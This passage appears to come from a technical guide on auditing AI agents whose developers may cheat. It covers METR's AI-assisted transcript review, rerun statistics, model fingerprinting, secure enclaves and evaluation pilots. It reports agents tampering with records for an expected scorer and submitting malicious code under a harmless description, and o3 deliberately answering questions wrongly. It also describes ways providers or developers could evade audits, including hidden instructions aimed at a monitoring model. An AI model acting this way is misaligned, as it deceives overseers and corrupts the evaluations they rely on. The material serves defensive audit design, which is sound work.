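Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. It ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. The agents listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, enough that reading the analysis became a problem too.

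The AI readers made several kinds of mistakes. One reader overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but METR judged only three to six of them to be real. The search for falsified commands missed one by the agent that had founded the message board, and an earlier search for deception had not detected the falsification at all.

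METR also found that the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second AI reader review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the plan.

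Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that the AI readers' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine calls the result "not exactly a complete study". METR would probably agree, but it argues that nobody could have covered so much material in the time available without AI.

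METR's conclusions reflect these limits. It was fairly confident about common behaviour, such as agents often writing that what they were doing was unintended, but more cautious about rare or hidden behaviour. Its searches found only weak signs of agents trying to evade humans, and it said they could have missed a few much clearer cases. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that fully investigating such questions could take weeks or months.

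### Using AI readers in a smaller audit

People can read all 260 transcripts, so an AI reader is more useful as a third opinion, preferably one from a different company than the agent. *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs, can search transcripts for refusals and misconfigured environments, and lets evaluators compare the AI's labels with people's labels.

That comparison has to include transcripts in which the AI found nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a manual check of logs that an AI reader had flagged. Such a check measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not recall, the share of real cases that the AI found. Suppose an AI reader flags 12 of the 200 scored runs, and the auditor then reads 50 of the other 188 at random and finds no failures. The 188 could still contain nine failures, because a random sample of 50 would miss all nine about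 6% of the time. That sample is too small for an audit with a limit of three failures.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on the question. If the auditor is looking for a rare and unmistakable act, such as an agent deleting a database, the search should be broad enough to miss as little as possible, because people can quickly dismiss the false alarms.

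### What the written reasoning adds

The agent's actions usually show whether it paid without approval, and its written reasoning can help explain why. An agent may leave a fraudulent invoice unpaid because it noticed the fraud, or because it misread the due date and planned to pay next week. Both runs pass, but the second doesn't show that the agent can recognize fraud.

A model's reasoning can also reveal options it considered but did not act on. Kirgis and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test and then answered honestly. Its final answer looked the same as if it had never considered underperforming. In another run, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well at physics and should answer some questions incorrectly. An evaluator who couldn't see that reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was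 bad at physics.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Someone who saw only their actions might guess that they wanted to steal the test's answers.

Written reasoning isn't a complete or reliable account of why a model acts. METR couldn't work out what some passages meant. A model may also learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if its developer penalises them in training. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it considered it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train against the reasoning. The payment auditor should ask whether the developer has done such training, because if it has, the absence of incriminating thoughts is much weaker evidence.

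A summary is a poor substitute for the full text. The AI reader that made malicious code sound harmless had the whole record, but anyone who saw only its summary would have missed the deception. A developer that summarises reasoning with its own model could unintentionally introduce the same bias. If the developer withholds the reasoning altogether, the auditor can still count payments, but it should mark questions about motive as "not assessable" rather than "nothing found".

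Developers worry that raw reasoning could reveal trade secrets, and the Hugging Face investigation offers a reasonable compromise. OpenAI let the investigators read the raw reasoning on its premises but allowed them to publish only 30 extracts word for word. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. Readers lost some detail, but the investigators had seen the originals when they drew their conclusions.

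### When the agent suspects a test

In a transcript, written reasoning is also the most direct sign of evaluation awareness, the agent's ability to tell a test from real use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but didn't publish how often either occurred, so readers can't estimate how much the results depend on evaluation awareness.

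Sometimes a test contains clues that it is a test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. The payment auditor can search its transcripts for similar clues before it blames the agent for being suspicious.

The rubric should distinguish suspicion about events within the scenario from suspicion that the scenario is an audit. An agent is doing its job when it considers that an email may be fraudulent or that the company may be running a phishing exercise for its staff. If it thinks "this company doesn't exist and no money will move", it is reasoning about the audit, which it will rarely do when customers use it.

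Suppose the agent expresses this last kind of suspicion in 60 of the 200 runs and pays the fraudster in none of them. All ten failures are then in the other 140 runs, a rate of 7.1%. That may be a better guide to ordinary use than the overall rate of 5%, but it could be too high, because the most artificial emails may also be the most obvious frauds, which the agent might have refused anyway. It could also be too low if the agent recognised the test in some of the 140 runs without writing it down.

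Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with records because they expected a scorer to read them, although OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. A payment agent that believes the money is fake may see no harm in sending it. The auditor therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes an agent look safer, and can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

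A better test uses pairs of scenarios that contain the same fraud and differ only in how realistic the company looks. If the agent pays more often in the realistic versions, the original failure rate was probably too low. An auditor who notices the suspicion only while reading the transcripts will have to ask the developer for another round of runs.

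## Rerunning samples and checking which model answered

If the developer allows another round of runs, the auditor should use part of it to check the first. It doesn't have to repeat all 200 scenarios, because 50 reruns can expose tampering in a much larger set. At 15 minutes a run, those 50 take about twelve and a half hours. The auditor should send the queries itself, through an API or at the developer's machine. It should pick the sample at random, and only after the developer has returned every transcript. A developer that knew the sample in advance could leave those 50 alone and tamper with the rest.

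### If reruns reproduce exactly

Suppose that the same scenario, settings and random seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices) always produce the same text. The developer has rewritten ten of 200 transcripts so that failures look like passes. The auditor reruns 50 scenarios and compares each result with the transcript the developer returned.

The auditor misses the tampering only if all ten altered transcripts are among the 150 it didn't pick. The chance of that is 150/200 for the first one. If the first is there, 149 of the other 199 transcripts are also unpicked, so the chance for the second is 149/199, and so on down to the tenth:

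(150/200) × (149/199) × … × (141/191) ≈ 0.052

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered transcript. That chance falls to 87% if the developer altered only seven, enough to meet the customer's limit, and to 25% if it altered only one.

The size of the full set hardly affects the chance of detecting tampering. If the developer had altered 5% of 20,000 transcripts, 50 random reruns would still include at least one altered transcript about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

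One mismatch is enough to show that something is wrong, because an accurately reported set would have none. The mismatch alone doesn't identify the cause, since somebody may have edited the transcript, run another checkpoint or written down the wrong setting.

Real models often give different outputs when rerun on the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, which then changes the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model, given one input 1,000 times with random word choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports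 occasional differences across thousands of answers from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds.

If the hardware and software stay the same, engineers can remove much of this variation by using calculation routines whose results don't depend on the machine's load. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, checks it, and goes back if it finds a mismatch. Its designers expect operators to need exact reproduction only for certain jobs, such as auditing. An auditor could reasonably ask for exact reproduction in the run protocol. For tests of an agent, the simulated mailbox and bank would also have to behave identically, down to the timestamps.

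### If outputs vary

Suppose that outputs vary between runs, and that the developer excluded ten failures by calling them crashes, then reported 0 failures in 190 runs. The auditor can't learn much by comparing individual transcripts, so it compares the failure rate in the reruns with the reported rate. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would split the failures this unevenly if both sets of runs had the same underlying rate.

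Together the two sets contain 240 runs. If the auditor finds one failure in its 50 reruns, the chance that a single failure would land in the auditor's set is 50/240, or 21%, which is no reason for suspicion. If it finds two, the chance that both would land there is:

(50/240) × (49/239) ≈ 0.043

This is below the usual 5% limit, so the auditor needs two failures. If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, the chance of getting at least two is 1 minus the chances of getting none and exactly one:

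1 − 0.95⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹) ≈ 1 − 0.077 − 0.202 ≈ 0.72

The auditor would therefore miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. With 100 reruns, the auditor would need three failures and would get them about 88% of the time. If the true failure rate were 3% rather than 5%, the auditor would catch the problem with 50 reruns only 44% of the time.

Two failures aren't proof of misconduct either. Even with honest reporting by the developer, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures in 190 runs about 15% of the time. Fifty reruns would then produce two or more failures about 9% of the time. The sensible response is to ask for more reruns and for the developer's logs.

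The calculation also assumes that the agent fails by chance. If it always fails in the same ten scenarios, and those are the ten that supposedly crashed, it will never fail in reruns of the other 190. The auditor should rerun the missing scenarios as well, and count them separately because they aren't a random sample. If the agent fails in all ten, the crashes will look very suspicious.

This table gives the chance that 50 reruns expose each kind of distortion, assuming that the agent really failed in ten of the 200 runs, by chance, and that the auditor samples only from the returned transcripts.

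| What the developer did | What it reported | Same seeds, exact reproduction | Varying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited ten failures into passes | 0 in 200 | 95% | 72% |
| Edited seven failures into passes | 3 in 200 | 87% | 24% |
| Dropped ten failures as crashes | 0 in 190 | 0% | 72% |
| Reran the ten failures with new seeds and kept passes | 0 in 200 | 0% | 72% |

The second row is the most worrying for the payment audit. A developer that only wants to meet the customer's limit can leave three failures in place, and the auditor then needs four failures in 50 reruns for the difference to be significant.

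The zeros appear because a genuine transcript reproduces perfectly from its own seed, even if the developer picked it from several attempts. The auditor can prevent much of this selection by issuing a seed with each serial number before the runs, so that a second attempt gives the same result as the first. If rounding still causes some variation, the developer could keep rerunning the test and pick the result it prefers, but it would have fewer outcomes to choose from.

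### Finding out which model is answering

If the developer used a special checkpoint for both the original runs and the reruns, the results would agree, but the auditor would learn little about customers' risk because customers would have a different agent. The auditor therefore also needs to check which model produced the results.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or numerical precision. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was Meta's Llama often changed its answer.

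Better tests compare what two models write. Most research on these tests concerns companies that host or resell other companies' models and can save money by secretly serving a cheaper version, often a quantized model, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The researchers usually have a trusted copy of the real model to compare against.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed the test that later work usually starts from. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted model and to the suspect one, and collects several answers from each. It then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers should be about as similar across the two sources as within each one. The test statistic is:

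average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × average similarity between them

The expected value is zero if the models are the same. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized models and models with hidden watermarks, with a 5% false alarm rate.

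The test nearly always detected a switch to a completely different model. It was weaker at telling Llama models apart, with about 75% power for the hardest pairs. When Llama 3 8B was trained further on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. This result is the most relevant to a developer-run audit, where the most likely substitute is another checkpoint of the same model.

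Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services' answers differed from the real model's about as much as a different model's would have. This doesn't prove fraud, because a company can also cause a difference by misconfiguring its software. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed this and say they didn't share the work with any tested company before publication.

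### How a provider can evade the test

Cai and colleagues tried several of these methods against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Trained text classifiers, which told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier research, did no better than guessing when one model was a quantized version of the other. Standard benchmarks were hardly more useful, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

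When the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantized version of a larger Llama model and the rest to the original, the power of the test by Gao and colleagues fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the provider replaced the model on every request. These results are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test was strong against most kinds of quantization. An auditor should probably measure the test's power on substitutions it has made itself before relying on a result that shows no substitution.

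A provider can also recognise the audit. If the auditor uses well-known questions, the provider can compare incoming prompts with a list of those questions, send the matches to the real model and use the cheap one for everybody else. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users could reliably catch a determined adversary.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests need fewer or shorter answers, and some handle mixing better. Several rely on language models being bad at producing random answers. When asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour, each model picks some options more often than others, and those options differ from model to model.

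Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the model for random numbers and strings, and use a small pilot to work out how many queries the auditor will need. They tried this on 17 commercial models, paired so that one stood in for another on 30% of requests. With 80 queries, the test caught the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. When the substitute was already known, the test could also estimate the share of substituted requests to within about 4 percentage points.

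The 85% covers only 218 of the 272 pairs. Zhang and colleagues set aside the other 54, whose models were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related. Similarity matters because, by their calculations, halving the substituted share roughly doubles the number of queries needed if the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never gives, but quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily. The answers of two checkpoints of the payment agent would probably overlap heavily.

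In the most recent test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends five multiple-choice prompts 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. The auditor counts how often the model picks each option and compares the counts with those from 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official model. A chi-squared test for each prompt checks whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor then combines the five results so that one very clear difference can outweigh four unclear ones.

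Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. In a closer study of four of the models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, at an estimated cost of less than five cents per audit. That average counts 15 substitutes and only one honest case for each model, so false alarms barely affect it. Even if the test had wrongly flagged the honest service 5% of the time, as its design allows, the average could still have been 99.7%.

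False alarms become common when the model is right but its configuration has changed. A neutral system prompt or a modest change in temperature sometimes caused one. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, at most 1% of audits recognized DeepSeek's model as itself. This is a nuisance for someone who only wants to know which model a reseller uses. The payment auditor also wants to know about changed instructions, so it would find an alarm useful, although the test can't show whether the model or the configuration caused the alarm.

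*KBF* (2026) instead asks about facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model tends to repeat the same wrong answers to such questions, so these mistakes can identify it. The questions also look more like ordinary use than 50 requests for a random letter.

None of these tests can prove which model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test by Gao and colleagues to check unofficial resellers, warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker model was successfully trained to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

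### Checking the transcript word by word

A test can be much more sensitive if the auditor can see the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, because even small changes to the weights affect them. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to calculate what the probabilities should be. They also vary slightly across hardware and software, and a provider can decline to supply them.

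Karvonen and colleagues use the seed to get around the variation. For each next token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. Anyone who has the weights, the settings and the seed can recreate the noise and work out which token should have won. The checker then calculates:

gap = the winning token's total − the total for the token in the transcript

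The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if rounding changed which of two closely scored tokens was chosen. A different model, or a person editing the text, tends to produce larger gaps.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a version with 4-bit weights almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation). Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to distinguish from the ordinary variation between two types of graphics processor.

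This suits agent transcripts well. The checker reads the finished transcript instead of generating a new one, so an early difference doesn't change all the text that follows. Reading is also faster than generating. If somebody inserted a request for approval into the transcript of scenario 57, the edit would pass the check only if its words matched the ones selected by the model's scores and the seeded noise, which is very unlikely. The auditor should look at the gaps passage by passage, though, because a short edit could have little effect on the average for a long transcript.

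Karvonen and colleagues also studied fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which can reveal after only two tokens that a model is running with 4-bit weights. These fingerprints are weaker evidence that the model wrote the transcript, because a developer could write the text itself, feed it to the right model and record a valid fingerprint.

The word-by-word check requires the model's weights. Anybody can run it on an open-weight model, but to check the payment agent, an outside auditor would have to run the checking software on the developer's premises and would then need to know that the weights loaded there are the ones customers get. Special hardware may eventually verify this.

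### Choosing something to compare with

Researchers testing a reseller can treat the original developer's API as a trusted reference. In a developer-run audit, the developer is under suspicion, so the auditor has to find its own reference. The best one available is usually the public product, which the auditor can query through an ordinary customer account.

To check which model answered the payment scenarios, the auditor could hide a fingerprint inside them. For example, each task might require the agent to make up a four-letter reference for its reply, or to choose one of ten free times for a call. The 200 transcripts would then contain 200 such choices, which the auditor could compare with the choices the public agent makes in similar tasks. This would be better than asking the developer to run 250 separate fingerprint prompts alongside the scenarios and later sending the same prompts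 to the public product, because the developer could use the real model for the fingerprint prompts and a more cautious one for the scenarios.

Nobody appears to have tested this on agents. The surrounding task would affect the choices, so the comparison tasks would have to be very similar. The customer version would also need to have the same system prompt and tools.

### The theory of auditing someone who may cheat

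Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, in which a company gives acceptable answers during an audit and behaves differently afterwards. Most of their work concerns models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and auditors who want to know how much more often one group gets a yes than another.

In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang looked for manipulation-proof audits. They assume the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, but not which one. After the audit, the company may switch to any model of that type that would have given the same answers to the auditor's questions. The audit is manipulation-proof if every such model has nearly the same difference between the groups, so the company gains almost nothing by switching.

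For example, suppose the auditor knows that a bank approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and that there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor asks about an income in the middle of the range. If the bank approves it, the cut-off is lower, and the auditor next asks about the middle of the lower half. Each question halves the possibilities, so ten questions are enough to find the cut-off (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The auditor then knows what the bank would decide for every customer, and the bank can't change its rule without contradicting an answer it has already given.

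The method depends on the model being simple. Augustin Godinot and colleagues, in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), proved that the advantage disappears if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data. No way of choosing questions then does better than picking them at random. If the bank can use any rule, its decision about one customer places no limit on its decision about the next. In experiments, they also found that models with greater capacity to fit arbitrary data are harder to audit robustly.

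The theorem is about estimating group differences, not about agents, but it still points to a problem for the payment auditor because large language models are extremely flexible. A developer could, in principle, have an agent that handles all 200 audited emails perfectly and pays the fraudster in all other cases. The auditor can't rule this out by choosing its 200 scenarios more cleverly, so it has to keep the developer from knowing which requests belong to the audit.

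The auditor can also use what it already knows about the right answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Jade Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, is based on the idea that a company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong. An auditor with its own set of correctly labelled cases can check whether the answers are accurate enough to be believable. This limits how much unfairness the company can hide, but the company can still hide some. The labelled cases must be private, because if they come from a public dataset, the company can prepare answers that look both fair and accurate.

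The control scenarios in the payment protocol apply the same idea. If the developer made the agent refuse every changed bank account during the audit, the agent would also refuse the ten that a manager had approved.

### What reruns cannot catch

Rerunning samples can't reveal special treatment that the developer applies to both runs. For example, if the developer applies an extra fraud filter to all requests from the auditor, the original transcripts and the reruns will match, and both will make the agent look safer than it is. An identity test sent through the same channel can't detect the filter either if the filter doesn't act on the test's prompts.

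Reruns also don't help if the developer has trained the agent on the scenarios, because the training stays in the model. They don't correct a mistake in the auditor's simulated bank either, because the mistake recurs in every run.

To detect special treatment, the auditor has to send requests that the developer doesn't recognise. It can open a customer account under another name, if the contract and the terms of service allow that, and spread the requests over several weeks. It should also use new scenarios, because a filter could look for the wording of the old ones. Miao and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes services that recognise audit requests. Fifty identical requests for a random letter are easy to recognise, but supplier emails about invoices would be harder to pick out because a payment agent receives them all day.

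The payment protocol already sets aside about 100 unused scenarios for a customer account. Suppose the developer's filter removed every failure from the audit, so that the audit reported 0 failures in 200 runs, while customers face a failure rate of 5%. By Fisher's test, the auditor needs three failures in 100 customer runs to show a significant difference, and it would see at least that many about 88% of the time. The difference could also come from familiarity with the released scenarios, so the auditor can send some of those through the customer account too. If the agent fails them there, familiarity can't be the reason.

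If the developer uses the agent only internally, the auditor could ask for records of the agent's ordinary work and compare them with its behaviour in the audit, but the developer would be supplying those records too.

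## Proving a run with secure hardware or cryptography

Reruns and fingerprints give the auditor only probabilities. Secure hardware and cryptography offer firmer evidence that an agreed test ran on an agreed model, and both can keep the developer's weights secret. With secure hardware, the test runs on a chip that signs a record of the software it loaded. The chip can also hide the test scenarios from the developer, so the auditor no longer has to disclose them before the run. The cryptographic method produces a mathematical proof that a particular calculation gave a particular result.

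### Enclaves and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even someone who controls the operating system sees only scrambled data.

When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that, if the design works, nobody can extract. "Attestation" here means this signed measurement, not an assurance from the developer's staff.

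In remote attestation, someone elsewhere checks that signed measurement. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match software the checker has approved, and the attestation must contain a random number the checker has just supplied. Without that number, a developer could reuse an attestation from an earlier honest run. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds to attest a processor and a graphics chip (GPU) together.

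An attestation establishes which software started, but not whether that software is any good. If the auditor's scoring rule contains a mistake, the enclave will still apply the rule to all 200 payment scenarios.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It would work like this for the payment audit:

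1. The auditor prepares the test code and the scenarios, and agrees them with a regulator. The enclave's basic software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and work out what its measurement should be.

2. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer can first load it into a separate enclave that produces a quantized version. That enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.

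3. The audit enclave starts and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt material for the enclave, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it. The enclave issues an attestation that covers both its software and its public key.

4. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the code and scenarios.

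5. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the auditor's code against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.

6. The code outputs a single overall result. The enclave signs an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the scenarios, and publishes it in a public log.

7. When a customer later uses the agent, the provider loads the model into another enclave, which compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer arrives with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

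The new keys in step 3 make it much harder for the developer to repeat a run secretly. If the developer starts a second enclave to get a better result, that enclave can't decrypt the scenarios the developer already holds, and the auditor would have to send them again. The developer could instead try to return the first enclave to an earlier state. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks among the attacks a system must resist, but their published protocol omits some of the replay protection that a real system would need.

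Limiting the output to a single result in step 6 protects the weights, because malicious test code could otherwise copy them out. But a score alone doesn't show how the agent passed. The developer and auditor could agree on code that sends full transcripts to the auditor, if the developer accepts that the agent's written reasoning will leave the enclave. The developer would eventually want to see the transcripts too, since it can't dispute a faulty scenario or fix the agent without knowing what went wrong.

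### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time required using CPUs instead of GPUs. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, a summarisation task, and ToxicChat for harmful conversation. This table compares the enclave with the same quantized model on a CPU outside the enclave, and with the unquantized model on a GPU.

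| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference, based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues report (5.80/0.12). They give the figure as 21.7, which is the ratio for the ordinary processor (2.61/0.12).

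Using an enclave would add little to the cost of the payment audit, but it could add weeks of delay. If the 260 runs total four million tokens, processing them would cost about $230 in the enclave and $5 on the GPU. A single enclave would take 25 days, while the GPU would take five and a half hours.

The gap in accuracy is a more serious problem than the price. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the quantized model's lower precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The attestation in step 2 proves that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If customers get the full model, a failure rate measured on the quantized one may be wrong for the model they use.

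GPUs with enclaves remove most of these difficulties. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown on Nvidia's hardware of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so an enclave can now hold models too big for one chip.

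### When the hardware fails

All this evidence depends on the chip being secure, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others interfere with the enclave while it runs or with its memory. A successful attack could expose the weights or the scenarios. It could also let someone forge an attestation, which would be worse for the audit's readers because the false result would appear to have hardware backing.

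The measurement covers the firmware (the chip's built-in software), so an auditor can refuse a machine with a known flaw but can't screen out flaws that nobody has published. Larger systems also give attackers more to observe, since the timing of messages between many GPUs might reveal something about the model.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes leaks more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the weights and scenarios.

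In a developer-run audit, the developer has the most to gain from a false result and may also keep the machine in its own building. A data centre owned by someone else is therefore a better place for the enclave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a stronger defence, a sealed case around each AI chip that erases the chip's secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The paper predicts that early versions will compromise on security. An audit at AI Assurance Level 4, which has to withstand deliberate deception, would need hardware already tested against attackers with physical access.

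### Pilots with Anthropic, Google and two safety institutes

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret data.

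The researcher prepared the test on mock files, as in OpenMined's earlier proposal, and both organisations read and signed the code. In the Attestable Audits protocol, by contrast, the auditor can keep its code secret from the developer. A developer that can read the code has less reason to fear that the code will copy out the weights, but may learn how the auditor scores the test.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving a test with five rows of data. Participants had to deal with so much technical detail that they asked for something as simple as the padlock symbol in a web browser. The trial also let the outside researcher see the model's structure, which a developer might not accept for its own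 model.

A 2026 pilot used real confidential material from both the developer and the testers. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it as the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's confidential material. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

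According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals and sent each side's material to the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* notes that an enclave doesn't provide this arrangement by itself, so engineers have to build the procedure on top of it.

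This is good evidence that a large developer will accept the method and that its lawyers and security staff can approve it. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for the payment audit. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the evaluators sent it sets of prompts, not long tasks with tools. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud. Enclaves are meant to remove the need to trust the machine's operator, but here the operator was also the developer under test.

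More tests are likely. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work on evaluating frontier models in enclaves, and NIST has announced a collaboration that will use PySyft. The main accounts of both pilots come from organisations that took part, so an outside attempt to break the system would be more informative than another successful demonstration.

### An auditor in a box

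An enclave can also run a language model that does some of the auditor's reading. In the "auditor in a box" design from 2026, an open-weight model inside the enclave answers agreed questions about private data. The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the exact prompts and code, and which output may be released. They then send their encrypted data to the enclave, which releases only that output.

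In the payment audit, this could help with one of the hardest questions, whether the developer secretly repeated any runs. The developer may not want to hand over its full job logs, which contain other projects, but it could send them to the enclave. The model would search the logs for jobs that used the payment scenarios, compare them with the 260 serial numbers, and answer yes or no. If the enclave releases one such answer a week, at most 52 bits can leave it in a year, far too few to carry a model's weights. But a single bit can still reveal a secret, such as whether the developer uses a particular training method.

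The model may make mistakes. If it wrongly reports an extra run, the developer needs a way to appeal, for example by sending further records for the model to assess under another agreed prompt. A developer might also hide instructions in its logs for the model to answer no. Because the model is public, the developer can practise this on its own computers until it works. The enclave also can't detect whether the developer left out some of its logs. An auditor would have to visit from time to time to check that the data still comes directly from the systems it is supposed to describe.

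*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested a related design on an Nvidia H100 and an Intel processor, both with enclave protection. A second language model monitors and rewords the first one's output. The designers chose the second model from a different company to make it less likely to share the first one's biases.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

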